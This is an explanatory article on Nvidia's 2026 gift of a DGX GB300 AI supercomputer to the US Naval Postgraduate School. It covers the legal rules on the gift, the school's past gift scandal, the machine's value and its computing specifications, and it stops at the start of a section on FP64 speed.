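# Nvidia's gift of a DGX GB300 supercomputer to the US Naval Postgraduate School

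## The gift, the school and the machine

On 22 July 2026 the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) commissioned a DGX GB300, an AI supercomputer made by Nvidia. NPS is a US Navy command in Monterey, California, that awards graduate degrees mainly to mid-career officers. Nvidia, the American company whose chips run much of the world's AI, had donated the machine to the NPS Foundation, a private non-profit that supports the school. The foundation installed it on campus. The school plans to use it for teaching, building AI models, weather and ocean research, and digital twins, which are computer models of particular objects or places.

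Four people cut the ribbon, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Launches First NVIDIA DGX GB300 AI Supercomputer in U.S. Military* (2026): Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive; Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US Pacific Command and a graduate of the school; Ann Rondeau, a retired vice admiral and the school's president; and Hank Plain, who chairs the board of the Naval Postgraduate School Foundation. The school scheduled half an hour for the ceremony, starting at two o'clock on the plaza outside its library, according to its *GB300 Ribbon Cutting* (2026). Huang signed the machine's outer panel and looked at student research posters. Afterwards, Rondeau questioned Huang and Paparo in front of the campus about AI and military leadership. The ceremony took place on the first day of a three-day gathering in Monterey that brought together more than 550 students,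 faculty, officials, investors and company staff, according to the foundation's *Converge @ NPS Expands Defense Innovation Through Research, Technology, and Strategic Collaboration* (2026).

### What "first in the US military" refers to

The school calls the machine the first DGX GB300 in the US military, a fairly narrow claim because it covers only one Nvidia model. The armed forces have used supercomputers for decades. NPS received one in 1960. In 1992, according to GovCIO Media's *NPS Launches First New NVIDIA AI Supercomputer in US Military*, Congress set up a Defense Department programme to supply them to military laboratories. NPS also already had smaller Nvidia AI systems, including some with chips of the same Blackwell generation.

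*Nvidia donates supercomputer to U.S. military university* (Nellis, 2026), a Reuters report, called the donation the first direct use of Nvidia's most advanced servers by the US military. The word "direct" matters because the Department of Energy also plans to put Blackwell chips into government supercomputers. Several outlets went further and called the machine the Pentagon's most powerful, which is a separate claim and depends on what one measures.

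### From the 2024 agreement to the 2026 launch

The launch came twenty months after the two sides signed the agreement behind it. Rondeau and Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of external affairs, signed the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) on 19 November 2024 at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside party share research work and resources. The Naval Postgraduate School named a first project, "Non-Physics Modeling and Scenario Generation", which was to produce a tool for simulation and mission planning. The school announced the agreement on 3 December, the date on the U.S. Navy's *Naval Postgraduate School Leverages AI and Simulation Technologies to Drive Innovation* (2024). Later accounts often give December as the month of signing, but the November date comes from the school's caption to a photograph taken that December.

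There are two accounts of how the partnership began. Captain Michael Owen, who leads the school's AI Task Force, said in an interview for Military Times' *Military’s largest supercomputer is now live at Navy base* (2026) that it started with Huang, who had expressed an interest in helping make NPS a leading AI institution. In 2024 the school had said it grew out of existing working relationships on simulation technology for training. Both may well be true, since staff can work together before a chief executive takes an interest.

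In 2025 the school used the agreement to set up an Nvidia AI Technology Center, a hub for AI research and teaching on the Monterey campus. According to the Naval Postgraduate School Foundation's *Accelerating AI at NPS*, its equipment included earlier DGX systems, small Jetson computers of the kind used in robots and vehicles, and Omniverse, Nvidia's software for building simulated environments. Dell Technologies and Sterling Computers joined Nvidia in donating the infrastructure to run it. The school was therefore already doing research on Nvidia equipment before the large machine came. In late October 2025 the foundation's executive vice president, Todd Lyons, and an Nvidia vice president discussed projects on maritime security, aviation maintenance and long-endurance flight that already used such tools.

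Nvidia announced the grant of the DGX GB300 at its conference in Washington on 28 October 2025 (Naval Postgraduate School Foundation, *Naval Postgraduate School and NVIDIA GTC DC 2025 Recap*, 2025). The donation had therefore been public for almost nine months when the machine's launch made the news in July 2026. The two events are easy to confuse because Nvidia used the word "commission" in its October headline, though it stated underneath that the system would "soon be operational".

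The machine was installed sometime between early November 2025 and 22 July 2026. The foundation had expected Nvidia to deliver it once the Secretary of the Navy accepted it, and expected it to be fully installed and working by the end of 2025. On 5 November 2025 the foundation still described the delivery as a future event. Nvidia and the school confirmed to Reuters that the machine was in place by the day of the ceremony. Vertiv (2026), the company that supplied the power and cooling equipment, announced its part a day later and gave no date for the work. The formal launch came nearly seven months after the foundation's target, though the machine may have been running for part of that time. None of the parties explained the gap when they announced the launch.

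### A naval command that awards degrees

The Navy founded the school in 1909, and it has been in Monterey for 75 years. It offers master's and doctoral degrees in subjects such as computer science and aerospace engineering, and emphasizes their use in warfare. Nvidia says the school has more than 1,500 students in residence and 600 faculty.

NPS works in some ways like any research university, with professors who run laboratories, students who write theses, and outside bodies that pay for projects. But it is a unit of the Navy, and it teaches only graduate students and only for national defence. Its students are serving officers and defence civilians from the Navy, the Marine Corps, the other US services and allied militaries. Most are a decade or so into their careers, many have seen combat, and they go straight back to more senior posts when they finish. NPS hopes a large computer will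 lead to research papers and graduates whom employers want, which is mostly what a civilian university would hope for. But NPS also knows where its graduates will work next, and some of them will decide how the forces buy and use AI.

The school shares its base with the Fleet Numerical Meteorology and Oceanography Center, which produces the Navy's forecasts, and with part of the Naval Research Laboratory. These neighbours matter at least for the weather research.

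The school presents the new machine as the latest in a long line of computers. It says it acquired its first electronic digital computer in 1953 and received a CDC 1604, serial number 1, in 1960. Seymour Cray, who later became the best-known designer of supercomputers, designed the 1604 for the Control Data Corporation, using transistors instead of vacuum tubes. The school used it for weather prediction, ocean forecasting and the analysis of fleet operations, and all three are among the uses planned for the new machine in 2026. Peter Denning, an emeritus professor of computer science at NPS, says that Gary Kildall wrote the first disk operating system for microcomputers while teaching there, and that the school was one of the first nodes of the ARPANET, the precursor to the internet.

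### How such a machine works, and what it is for

An ordinary computer does most of its work on a central processing unit, or CPU, which has relatively few powerful cores and handles varied instructions, often one after another. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to colour the pixels of a screen, where neighbouring pixels need much the same calculation.

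AI uses the same kind of arithmetic. Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which consist largely of big tables of numbers called weights. To produce one output, the computer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and so on. A single layer of a network may require thousands of these sums, and none depends on another in the same layer, so a GPU can work on them at the same time. Weather models similarly divide the atmosphere into boxes and apply the same equations in each, although neighbouring boxes then have to exchange their results.

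A supercomputer is a machine far faster than the ordinary computers of its time, though the term has no fixed threshold. In practice, it now means many processors joined by fast links and working on one problem. The DGX GB300 has 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs, on 18 trays of four GPUs and two CPUs each. (Nellis wrote that Nvidia and the school had not disclosed the system's size, but the school gave these numbers in a release the same day.) Fast links matter because a large AI model does not fit in one GPU's memory. Engineers split it across several GPUs, which must exchange partial results at every step, and slow links would leave the GPUs idle.

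Researchers use such a machine both to train AI models and to run them. Training sets a model's weights. Suppose an oceanographer wants to predict wave height from wind readings. The weights start out more or less random. The computer takes a past wind reading, calculates a wave height from it, and compares the result with the height a buoy measured at the time. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and goes on to the next reading. After a great many rounds, the predictions become useful if the data are good. Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the model calculates a forecast from new wind readings. Training a large model takes a huge amount of computing before anyone benefits from it. Inference takes much less computing each time, but it has to be repeated for every question from every user.

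A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the best-known example. They learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Adapting a foundation model usually involves fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. A navy might fine-tune a general language model on its own planning documents, which costs far less than building a new model from scratch.

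A digital twin is a computer model of a particular object or place that its operators regularly update with measurements of the real one. An ordinary simulation might show how underwater vehicles generally behave in a current, while a twin would represent one vehicle in one stretch of water and change as that vehicle reported its position and heading. Companies often use the term more loosely for almost any detailed simulated environment, as Nvidia does in some of its statements about NPS.

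### The uses that the school and Nvidia have stated

Nearly all public information about the machine's purpose comes from the donor or the recipient. The school, the foundation, Nvidia and Vertiv have each published statements, and all have an interest in how the project looks. Nextgov's *Naval Postgraduate School launches AI supercomputer in first for military* and the local paper Monterey County Now mostly followed the school's release. Reuters and Military Times did their own reporting, but Military Times' main source on the machine's uses was Owen, a school official, so the interview adds more detail than independent confirmation. The Next Web's *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military’s top science school* was somewhat sceptical. It quoted Huang calling AI a coming "backbone of America's defense" and noted that his company supplies much of that backbone.

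The fullest list of uses is in the Naval Postgraduate School's *NVIDIA DGX GB300*, a page on its website. In plainer words, the school intends to:

- develop AI for weather modelling, ocean research, operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocating resources), cybersecurity and disaster response;
- train large foundation models on data from military operations;
- fine-tune language models for naval planning, intelligence and operations;
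- train groups of AI agents that act together or against each other, for work on fleet tactics;
- train models on artificial data where the real data are secret, scarce or out of reach;
- run training scenarios in which AI systems improve by playing against themselves, or in opposing red and blue teams;
- make AI systems safer and harder for an adversary to disrupt;
- try out new AI capabilities quickly before they pass to the fleet.

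The school's press release named only the subjects in the first item, so weather and disaster relief made up most of the public case for the machine. Intelligence work and fleet tactics appear on the website.

Nvidia also lists high-fidelity simulations and digital twins as uses. In October 2025 Randolph Pugh, a retired colonel who then led the AI Task Force, spoke of training and running "NPS GPT", the school's own language model tool, on the new machine. Owen gave Military Times further examples, including logistics, such as how to distribute food and ammunition across a very large force, and spotting threats in computer network traffic. Owen also hoped for weather forecasts detailed enough for a local operation, for which a model with a 50-kilometre grid is too coarse.

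Owen also distinguished this work from that of the Defense Department's supercomputing centre in Vicksburg, Mississippi. Owen said the centre is for operational use, by people who have a model and need to run it, while NPS aims to change and improve the models themselves. The distinction is not very firm, because the school wants some of what it develops to reach the fleet.

On the day of the launch, all of this was still only planned. Nvidia wrote that researchers at the school were already using AI to model sea conditions and predict changes in the atmosphere, and that the DGX GB300 "will now power these workloads on campus". Trenton Hancock, the school's chief information officer, expected use to be somewhat restricted at first, with staff carefully managing demand while they brought the system into service.

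## Accepting a supercomputer as a gift

The DGX GB300 came to Monterey in stages: the 2024 CRADA, the donation to the NPS Foundation, and the installation at the school, for which Vertiv, DDN and VAST Data contributed infrastructure, storage and technical help. Legally, there are at least two deals here, a research agreement and a gift, and different rules apply to each, though press accounts tend to treat them as one.

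### The research agreement

A CRADA is an agreement under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a law that Congress passed in 1986 so that federal laboratories could do research with companies without a purchase contract. The laboratory may contribute staff, services, buildings, equipment and intellectual property, but it may not pay its partner. The partner may contribute all of these and money. The partners can agree in advance who will own or license any inventions, and the government normally keeps the right to use them for its own purposes. The partners can also keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. The law excludes procurement contracts, so the Navy could not use a CRADA to buy a computer.

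The Naval Postgraduate School has more than 40 cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with industry, so the one with Nvidia is fairly routine, at least in form. It gave the two staffs a legal basis for working together. It may also have made the machine easier to accept, because a partner may contribute equipment to joint research. But the school and the foundation both call the machine a donation that supports the CRADA, and a separate law governs donations to military schools.

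### The rules on gifts

That law is section 2601 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. It lets the secretary of a military department accept property or money for the benefit of a school under that secretary's control, and then use it without further authorization from Congress. The secretary may not accept a gift if:

- using it would break a rule that already binds the programme concerned;
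- the donor attaches conditions that conflict with law or regulation;
- the secretary determines that using it would reflect badly on the ability of the department or its people to do their duties fairly and objectively; or
- the secretary determines that using it would compromise the integrity of a programme or of someone involved in it, or even the appearance of integrity.

These rules don't bar a gift from a company that sells to the military. The last two limits apply only if the secretary decides they do, so they depend heavily on one official's judgement. There is some outside check, because the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, must periodically audit accepted gifts and report the results to Congress.

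Congress widened the section on 23 December 2024, the same month that NPS announced its agreement with Nvidia. The secretary may now also accept free services from a non-profit that exists to support a "professional military education institution". This could matter at NPS because the foundation installed the supercomputer. However, the section does not define the term, and NPS is mainly a graduate university, so it is unclear whether the school qualifies. Neither NPS nor the foundation names the legal authority for the installation in its account of it.

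The Navy also has its own rules about which gifts each official may accept. In 2012 the president of NPS could accept gifts worth up to $12,000, and the Chief of Naval Operations and two other senior officials could accept gifts worth up to $60,000, according to the Naval Inspector General's *Senior Official Case 201103025; Alleged Mismanagement by VADM Daniel T. Oliver* (2012). The higher limit came from the Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 4001.2J* (2009), which the Navy has since replaced, so the current figures may differ. A supercomputer would exceed any limit of that size, which is presumably why the foundation expected the Secretary of the Navy to accept the DGX GB300.

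The same 2009 instruction barred foundations from passing on a gift that the Navy would have refused from the donor directly. On that principle, the Navy should have accepted the machine through the NPS Foundation only if it could have taken the same machine directly from Nvidia.

Who first suggested the gift also matters, because the Defense Department's financial regulations, as they stood in 2012, forbade staff to solicit or encourage gifts and forbade officials to accept any that came about that way. Captain Owen said the partnership began with Huang's interest in the school, which is consistent with such a rule. But Owen was talking about the partnership as a whole, and it is not clear who first proposed donating a DGX GB300.

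Navy Region Southwest's *Gifts*, a web page on gifts to the school and its base, says the Navy also declines gifts that might make it appear to grant the donor favours, or that might bring the donor "unwarranted publicity" at the department's expense. It will normally decline a gift if accepting it would look like an endorsement of the donor or its products. The ceremony, at which the donor's chief executive signed the machine and cut a ribbon with a serving admiral, seems at first to conflict with these rules. But "normally" and "unwarranted" leave room for judgement, and most universities thank large donors in public. The Navy's reasoning is not public.

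### Who owns the machine

The machine's owner is not public either. The school says it manages the machine, but that does not mean it owns it.

The Navy seems more likely than the Naval Postgraduate School Foundation to own the supercomputer. The foundation wrote in 2025 that the machine would be delivered after the Secretary of the Navy accepted it, and that the foundation handles all gifts of technology and equipment to the school. If the foundation had meant to keep the machine, it is unclear what the secretary would have been accepting. However, the school's statements in July 2026 mention the donation to the foundation but no later transfer to the government, so the foundation might conceivably own the machine and let the school use it.

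If the government owns the machine, federal property rules govern its repair, transfer and disposal, but if the foundation owns it, a private charity has some control over a computer that is connected to the school's network and may one day hold sensitive military data. It is also unclear who owns the other firms' equipment, because the school describes what they supplied as "contributions", which could mean gifts, loans or discounts.

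Paperwork that would settle this probably exists. The 2009 instruction required Navy officials to advise donors to make their offers in writing and to state any conditions explicitly. An offer letter and the Navy's acceptance should show who took ownership of the DGX GB300, what value the parties put on it and whether Nvidia asked for anything in return.

### The 2012 investigation

Gifts to NPS have been investigated before. In November 2011 the Naval Inspector General, the Navy's internal investigator, began looking into complaints of waste and mismanagement at the school, and the case came to include gifts from the foundation. Two of the resulting reports, from October and November 2012, covered the school as a whole and its president, Daniel Oliver, a retired vice admiral.

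Much of the giving was in order. From 2007 onwards the foundation gave the Navy more than $900,000 in cash and property by the proper route. One gift from those years looks like a small forerunner of the DGX GB300. A private corporation donated $250,000 worth of computer network hardware to NPS through the foundation, and a senior Navy official accepted it because the value was above Oliver's limit. (The investigators did not examine whether accepting each of these gifts was appropriate.)

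The problem was money that the foundation never formally gave to the Navy. In December 2008 someone at the school wanted about $10,000 to bring a Nobel laureate to Monterey, but NPS could pay an honorarium of only $2,000 without higher approval. The foundation had been planning to give the Navy $50,000 for recruiting and keeping faculty. Instead it kept the money in its own account and paid the laureate from that. One email about the account read, "we write the checks (avoids some navy rules)". Between 2009 and 2011 the foundation made 62 payments from the account, totaling nearly $48,000, for things like dinners, receptions, wine and travel by job candidates' spouses. Oliver approved the spending, but none of the usual controls applied because the Navy had never accepted the money as a gift.

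Oliver told the investigators that he had not known the foundation held such an account. They compared this statement with his emails and concluded that his testimony was false and misleading. They also noted that in 2010 Oliver had taken action against another official at the school for improperly accepting gifts from the foundation.

The investigators saw a wider attitude behind all this. The Naval Inspector General's *Command Inspection of Naval Postgraduate School* (2012) says that NPS "chooses not to follow governing Navy rules" in most of its programmes because it would not reconcile its academic ideals with them. Leaders and faculty told the investigators that a university could not be run as a Navy command. Senior academics traded emails about how to neutralize the school's lawyers. According to Monterey County Now, the inspectors were angriest that Oliver had moved the lawyers out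 of the main building while the foundation had prime space in it.

The finding most relevant to the 2026 gift is probably that neither NPS nor the foundation could be shown to have checked whether donations came from a "prohibited source", which broadly means anyone who does business with the official's agency or wants to. Ethics rules require extra review of gifts from such sources, and the investigators recommended that both organizations start checking. A year earlier, the DoD Inspector General's *U.S. Naval Academy Officials Did Not Adhere to Contracting and Gift Policies* (2011) had described comparable failures at another Navy school. Academy officials had accepted gifts of goods and services without proper authorization, failed to record all of them, and wrongly accepted $343,208 in corporate money.

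Nobody concealed that the DGX GB300 came from Nvidia. But Nvidia has an interest in military sales, so one would expect the Navy to have given the offer the extra review. It is not known whether the Navy did so.

### What changed after 2012

The Inspector General recommended that the Secretary of the Navy take away the school's authority to accept gifts until it had revised its rules and trained its staff. The investigators called the foundation's willingness to do things for NPS that NPS could not properly do itself "inexcusable and intolerable", and they asked the secretary to consider whether the school and the foundation should have any relationship at all.

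Baldor (2012) reported for the Associated Press, in *Navy fires grad school president, citing mismanagement*, that the secretary, Ray Mabus, had fired both Oliver and the provost, Leonard Ferrari. The radio station KAZU reported instead that Oliver resigned and that Ferrari lost the provost's post and went on leave. Robert Work, the under secretary, told reporters that the investigations had cast no doubt on the quality of the school's teaching or research.

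The school's relationship with the foundation continued. By the time the report came out, the foundation had decided to stop reimbursing staff from its own accounts and had offered the remaining money to the Navy in the proper way. The school has replaced its gift instruction at least once. Version 4001.1E was in force in 2012, and the Navy's website now refers to 4001.1F. The school's president has authority to accept gifts today, but it is unclear whether the Navy ever withdrew that authority.

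The foundation now works under a memorandum of understanding with the Department of the Navy. It also has a partnership intermediary agreement with the school, under which a non-profit helps a federal laboratory find and work with outside partners. The foundation argues that channelling all equipment gifts through it "ensures transparency with the Department of the Navy". That may well be true, and it would be an improvement on 2009, but it does not let outsiders see the terms of the Nvidia gift.

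### What the machine is worth

The only published figure for the machine's value is about $15 million. The Next Web attributed it to "one estimate" without saying who made it or how, and added that neither Nvidia nor the school had confirmed any figure. The estimate can therefore only be checked against prices for similar equipment.

The $15 million figure looks high for the rack alone. It works out to about $208,000 for each of the 72 GPUs, including the rest of the rack's hardware. In 2024, HSBC analysts estimated that Nvidia's previous rack of this type, the GB200 NVL72, would sell for about $3 million, or about $42,000 per GPU. The GB300 is newer and better, and the $3 million was a forecast rather than a list price, but a fivefold price increase in one generation would be surprising.

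The estimate could be right if it covers much more than the rack. The school also received storage, infrastructure and technical help from the other firms, as well as money for research projects that need the machine. Software licences and several years of support could add a lot. But for the total to reach $15 million, these extras would have to be worth several times as much as the rack. It seems more plausible that the rack is worth a few million dollars, and the value of the whole package is unknown.

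Nvidia makes the DGX GB300 itself, so the gift cost the company what it spent to build one, plus any profit it would have made by selling that rack to someone else.

### A gift, a purchase or rented time

NPS could have bought a supercomputer or rented time on one in a commercial cloud. The main attraction of the gift was that the Navy did not have to pay the purchase price. The donation also "sidesteps the usual competitive-bid machinery", as The Next Web put it. Federal law generally requires open bidding for a purchase of this size, and an agency that wants one particular brand has to justify that in writing.

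The school says that accepting the supercomputer as a gift let it field the machine rapidly. Almost nine months passed between Nvidia's announcement of the grant and the formal launch, though the foundation had hoped for about two months. A competitive purchase might easily have taken longer, but nobody has published a plan for one, so the school's claim is hard to judge.

Bidding takes time partly because the buyer has to work out what it needs. NPS would have had to decide how much memory its researchers require and whether to prioritise its weather models or its language models, which run best on somewhat different hardware. Rival suppliers such as AMD could then have made offers. With a gift, the school starts with the donor's product and looks for uses that suit it. The DGX GB300 may be close to what NPS would have chosen anyway, but there was no competitive bidding to test this.

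Whether renting would have been cheaper depends mostly on how much the machine is used. Its 72 GPUs can supply 72 × 8,760 = 630,720 GPU-hours a year. If a cloud company charged $4 per GPU-hour (a round number for illustration), a year of constant use would cost about $2.5 million, and the total rent would exceed the price of a $3 million rack after roughly fourteen months. If researchers used the GPUs only a quarter of the time, rent would be about $630,000 a year and would take nearly five years to reach $3 million. The rack's owner must also pay for electricity, staff and repairs, which delays the break-even point further.

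Renting also lets a school stop paying when demand falls and move to newer chips when they appear, while a donated rack becomes outdated. But a commercial cloud needs Defense Department authorization before it may hold sensitive military data, and students learn less about running a supercomputer without physical access to one. Renting would not necessarily have ended the school's reliance on Nvidia, because cloud companies rent out Nvidia chips too.

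Free equipment can also lead to spending later. The machine runs on Nvidia's Mission Control software and will need maintenance. It would help to know how long the software licences and support last, and who pays when they run out. The foundation has also written of plans to expand the school's infrastructure, and the easiest way to expand an Nvidia system is to add more Nvidia equipment. There is no sign, however, that NPS promised to buy anything, and the secretary could not lawfully have accepted conditions that conflict with procurement rules.

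### Learning on one supplier's equipment

The more serious worry about the gift is its effect on the students, some of whom will later help decide what the military buys. The Next Web called the school "a training ground for the customers who will one day write the requirements". A requirement is a formal statement of what the military needs, written before any bidding. An officer who has spent two years with Nvidia's tools might, without any improper intent, write one that only Nvidia can easily meet, because those are the tools the officer knows.

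The machine is only part of this exposure. The foundation has also put $825,000 into its Digital Trident AI Challenge, which supports seven teams of faculty and students. The challenge is explicitly meant to use Nvidia technology available at the school, so researchers who want the money have a reason to build on Nvidia's products. Its projects range from guidance for low-cost missiles to aircraft maintenance tools that work without a network. According to Sterling Computers, the foundation named Nvidia, Dell Technologies and Sterling its three corporate partners of the year for 2025. The money, hardware and recognition all favour the same few suppliers, although none of this is improper in itself and the foundation's job is to attract such firms.

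How much this would sway later purchases is uncertain. There is no documented case of an NPS graduate steering a contract towards Nvidia, and the machine has not been there long enough for one to arise. Nvidia already dominates the market, so many of these officers would have encountered its products anyway. Some of what they learn, such as how to prepare data, test a model or tell when its output is unreliable, will carry over to other hardware. Skill in Nvidia's own software, like Omniverse, carries over less well.

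The school's case for the partnership starts with its officers' needs. In the Naval Postgraduate School's account of the launch, Owen argued that AI technologies will exist whatever the military does, and that what matters is whether future leaders can "evaluate their limitations, apply them ethically, and employ them responsibly". Officers are more likely to learn a system's limits by training models and watching them fail than by reading. The school also argues that working with private firms brought it expertise as well as equipment, and that the result is an example for others to follow.

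This is a good argument for giving officers a powerful computer, but a weaker one for accepting it as a gift from a single supplier, because a machine that the Navy had bought or rented could have taught the same lessons. The school's best answer is probably that the choice in 2025 may have been between this machine and no machine of its kind, and that officers who have used one are at least better placed to question a salesman's claims. The school could also reduce the risk at modest cost, for instance by having students run the same task on a rival's chips and compare the results.

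### A comparable gift in Florida

The University of Florida accepted a similar but much larger gift in 2020. Nvidia gave $25 million in hardware, software, training and services. Chris Malachowsky, an Nvidia co-founder and a graduate of the university, gave another $25 million, and the university added $20 million. The university used these contributions to add 140 Nvidia DGX systems, containing 1,120 GPUs, to its HiPerGator supercomputer.

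That gift did lead to research results. University and Nvidia researchers used the machine to train GatorTron, a language model with 8.9 billion weights for medical records. They trained it on more than 90 billion words, mostly from the university hospitals' notes with patients' identities removed. It did better than earlier, smaller medical models on five tasks, including picking out medical concepts in doctors' notes and answering questions about the notes.

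Besides the hardware, the university relied on a huge store of clinical text that few others could use, and it set out to hire 100 more faculty members for AI. NPS would need similar data, perhaps the Navy's ocean measurements or maintenance records, and people with the time to work on it. The Florida case also bears on the worry about dependence. When the university upgraded HiPerGator, it approved $24 million for a new system, also built on Nvidia chips. This may have been the best choice available, but a donor would hope for this kind of later sale.

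### The inquiries into Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia itself came under scrutiny four months after the launch, though no source connects these events with the machine in Monterey. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement, but the background was his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. On 23 November the board announced that it had reinstated him after US government assurances that his return posed no national security risk (McKenzie, 2026, *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations*). At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Two days later, the congressional committees that had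 questioned him in private reported that he had answered "I do not recall" 138 times (PBS News, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*).

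## What the machine can compute

The Naval Postgraduate School rates its DGX GB300 at up to 1,440 petaflops (PFLOPS). A petaflops is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. This rating is for calculations on numbers with barely one digit of accuracy. Nvidia lists a speed of 100 teraflops (0.1 PFLOPS) for numbers with about sixteen digits in its datasheet for the same rack design, the GB300 NVL72.

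### From the chip to the rack

Each Blackwell Ultra GPU consists of two pieces of silicon with 208 billion transistors in total. A link of 10 terabytes a second (TB/s; a terabyte is a trillion bytes) connects the two, so software can treat them as one chip. According to Nvidia's technical article on the chip, the full design has 160 blocks called streaming multiprocessors, each with 128 general arithmetic units and four tensor cores. The general units work on individual numbers, while a tensor core multiplies two small grids of numbers and adds up the products in a single instruction. Neural networks mostly need this second kind of arithmetic. The machine's headline figures include only the tensor cores.

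Besides the 18 compute trays, the rack has nine trays of switches for NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. The switches let any GPU exchange data with any other at 1.8 TB/s, counting both directions, for a total of about 130 TB/s across the rack. Each GPU also has a network connection for traffic that leaves the rack, with about a ninth of the GPU's NVLink speed.

A language model with a trillion weights fills 1 TB at one byte per weight. A Blackwell Ultra GPU has 0.288 TB of memory, so engineers have to divide the model among at least four GPUs. In practice they need more, because the GPUs also need room for the text they are processing. Engineers commonly give each GPU a slice of every layer. Each GPU calculates its part of the layer's result, and the GPUs have to exchange these parts before the next layer can start. A model with 100 layers needs at least 100 exchanges for every word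 it produces. If the exchanges take longer than the arithmetic, adding GPUs makes the model slower.

Many large models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a few of the model's many sub-networks process any given word. The sub-networks sit on different GPUs, so data must move between them. Nvidia's older servers typically linked eight GPUs by NVLink, and larger groups had to exchange data over the slower network. With 72 linked GPUs, engineers can usually run the whole model over NVLink.

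It is hard to say how much speed the links between GPUs add. Nvidia projected that its previous 72-GPU rack, the GB200 NVL72, would run a trillion-weight language model 30 times faster than older GPUs on a network, but the two systems had different chips as well as different links. The linked GPUs act only roughly like the "single, massive GPU" that Nvidia describes, because each can read its own memory about nine times as fast as it can receive data from the others. Programmers therefore still have to think about where they put data.

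### The two memory figures

High-bandwidth memory stacks memory chips right beside the processor and links them to it through thousands of parallel connections. Each Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 gigabytes of it, in eight stacks of 12 chips. The machine's 72 GPUs together have 20.7 TB, which the school gives as 20 TB.

The school also lists 37 TB of "fast memory", which is the same 20 TB of GPU memory plus 17 TB that belongs to the CPUs. The CPU memory is a cheaper type and much slower. In total, the CPU memory can deliver 14 TB/s, while the GPU memory can deliver 576 TB/s, about 41 times as much. A researcher can therefore load 37 TB of data into the machine, but work that depends on the CPU memory will run more slowly.

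The speed of the memory matters as much as its size, because the GPUs have to read all of a simple language model's weights for each word it produces. A single GPU couldn't hold the 1 TB model above, but if it could, it would need an eighth of a second per word. All 72 GPUs, reading their shares at the same time, would need less than two thousandths of a second.

### Precision

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. FP64, often called double precision, uses 64 bits and keeps about sixteen significant digits. FP8 uses eight bits. FP4 uses four and can represent only zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so software has to round everything else to one of these.

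Suppose four weights in a neural network are 0.030, 0.011, −0.007 and 0.002. Rounded directly to FP4, they would all become zero. Nvidia's version of the format, NVFP4, avoids this by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor, chosen so that the largest number in the block becomes 6. Here the factor is 0.005:

| Weight | Divided by 0.005 | Nearest FP4 value | Multiplied back |
|---|---|---|---|
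| 0.030 | 6 | 6 | 0.030 |
| 0.011 | 2.2 | 2 | 0.010 |
| −0.007 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −0.0075 |
| 0.002 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |

The last weight is now wrong by 25%. But if every input is 1, the four weights add up to 0.035 instead of 0.036, an error of about 3%, because some of the rounding errors cancel. A real layer adds up thousands of such products, and this cancellation is much of the reason neural networks tolerate rough numbers. Physical simulations often tolerate them less well, because each step starts from the result of the last one and small errors can grow over thousands of steps.

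Lower precision speeds up computation and saves memory. The DGX GB300 is three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8, and FP4 numbers take up about half the space.

Researchers can train a model largely, but not entirely, in FP4. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion weights trained this way on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 62.58%, against 62.62% for a model trained in FP8. It did somewhat worse on programming, at 56.67% against 59.52%. The researchers kept about 16% of the model's main layers in a 16-bit format, along with several other sensitive parts. When they put all the main layers into FP4, training failed. The FP4 speed therefore applies to only part of training, even with Nvidia's own method.

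### Dense and sparse speeds

The school gives two speeds for each format, "dense" and "sparse". In dense arithmetic, the GPU carries out every multiplication. For sparse arithmetic, engineers set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, usually the two smallest in magnitude, and the GPU skips the multiplications that use them. If the weights are 0.9, 0.1, −0.7 and 0.05, only 0.9 and −0.7 remain. Nvidia's sparse speed figure still counts all four multiplications, including the two that the GPU skips.

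A model only benefits if someone has prepared it this way, which can reduce its accuracy. The dense figures, 1,080 PFLOPS at FP4 and 360 PFLOPS at FP8, are therefore the better guide for most work at the school. Each of the 72 GPUs provides 15 PFLOPS at FP4 and 5 PFLOPS at FP8, with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. These numbers match Nvidia's figures for the chip.

Nvidia's product page for the DGX GB300 seems to misstate the machine's FP8 speed. It gives 720 PFLOPS "without sparsity", while the school lists 720 as the sparse speed and 360 as the dense one. The school is almost certainly right, because Nvidia's technical article gives 5 PFLOPS of dense FP8 per GPU, or 360 for all 72 GPUs.

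Even the dense figures are upper limits, and many programs will fall far short of them. At 15 PFLOPS and 8 TB/s, a GPU has to do nearly 1,900 operations on each byte it reads from memory to stay fully busy. When it runs a language model for one person, it does about four, or 0.2% of the peak, because each FP4 weight takes up half a byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition. To do much better, the machine has to process hundreds of requests at once, so that it can read the weights once for all of them.

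Software can also limit the machine's speed. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) tested the B300, the version of Blackwell Ultra for smaller servers, on a model for three-dimensional images. The model ran slower in FP8 than in a 16-bit format, although FP8 should in theory be twice as fast. It also ran fastest on four GPUs and slowed down on eight. The researchers blamed immature software, which may well improve. Nobody has published comparable measurements for the machine in Monterey.

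### The loss of FP64 speed

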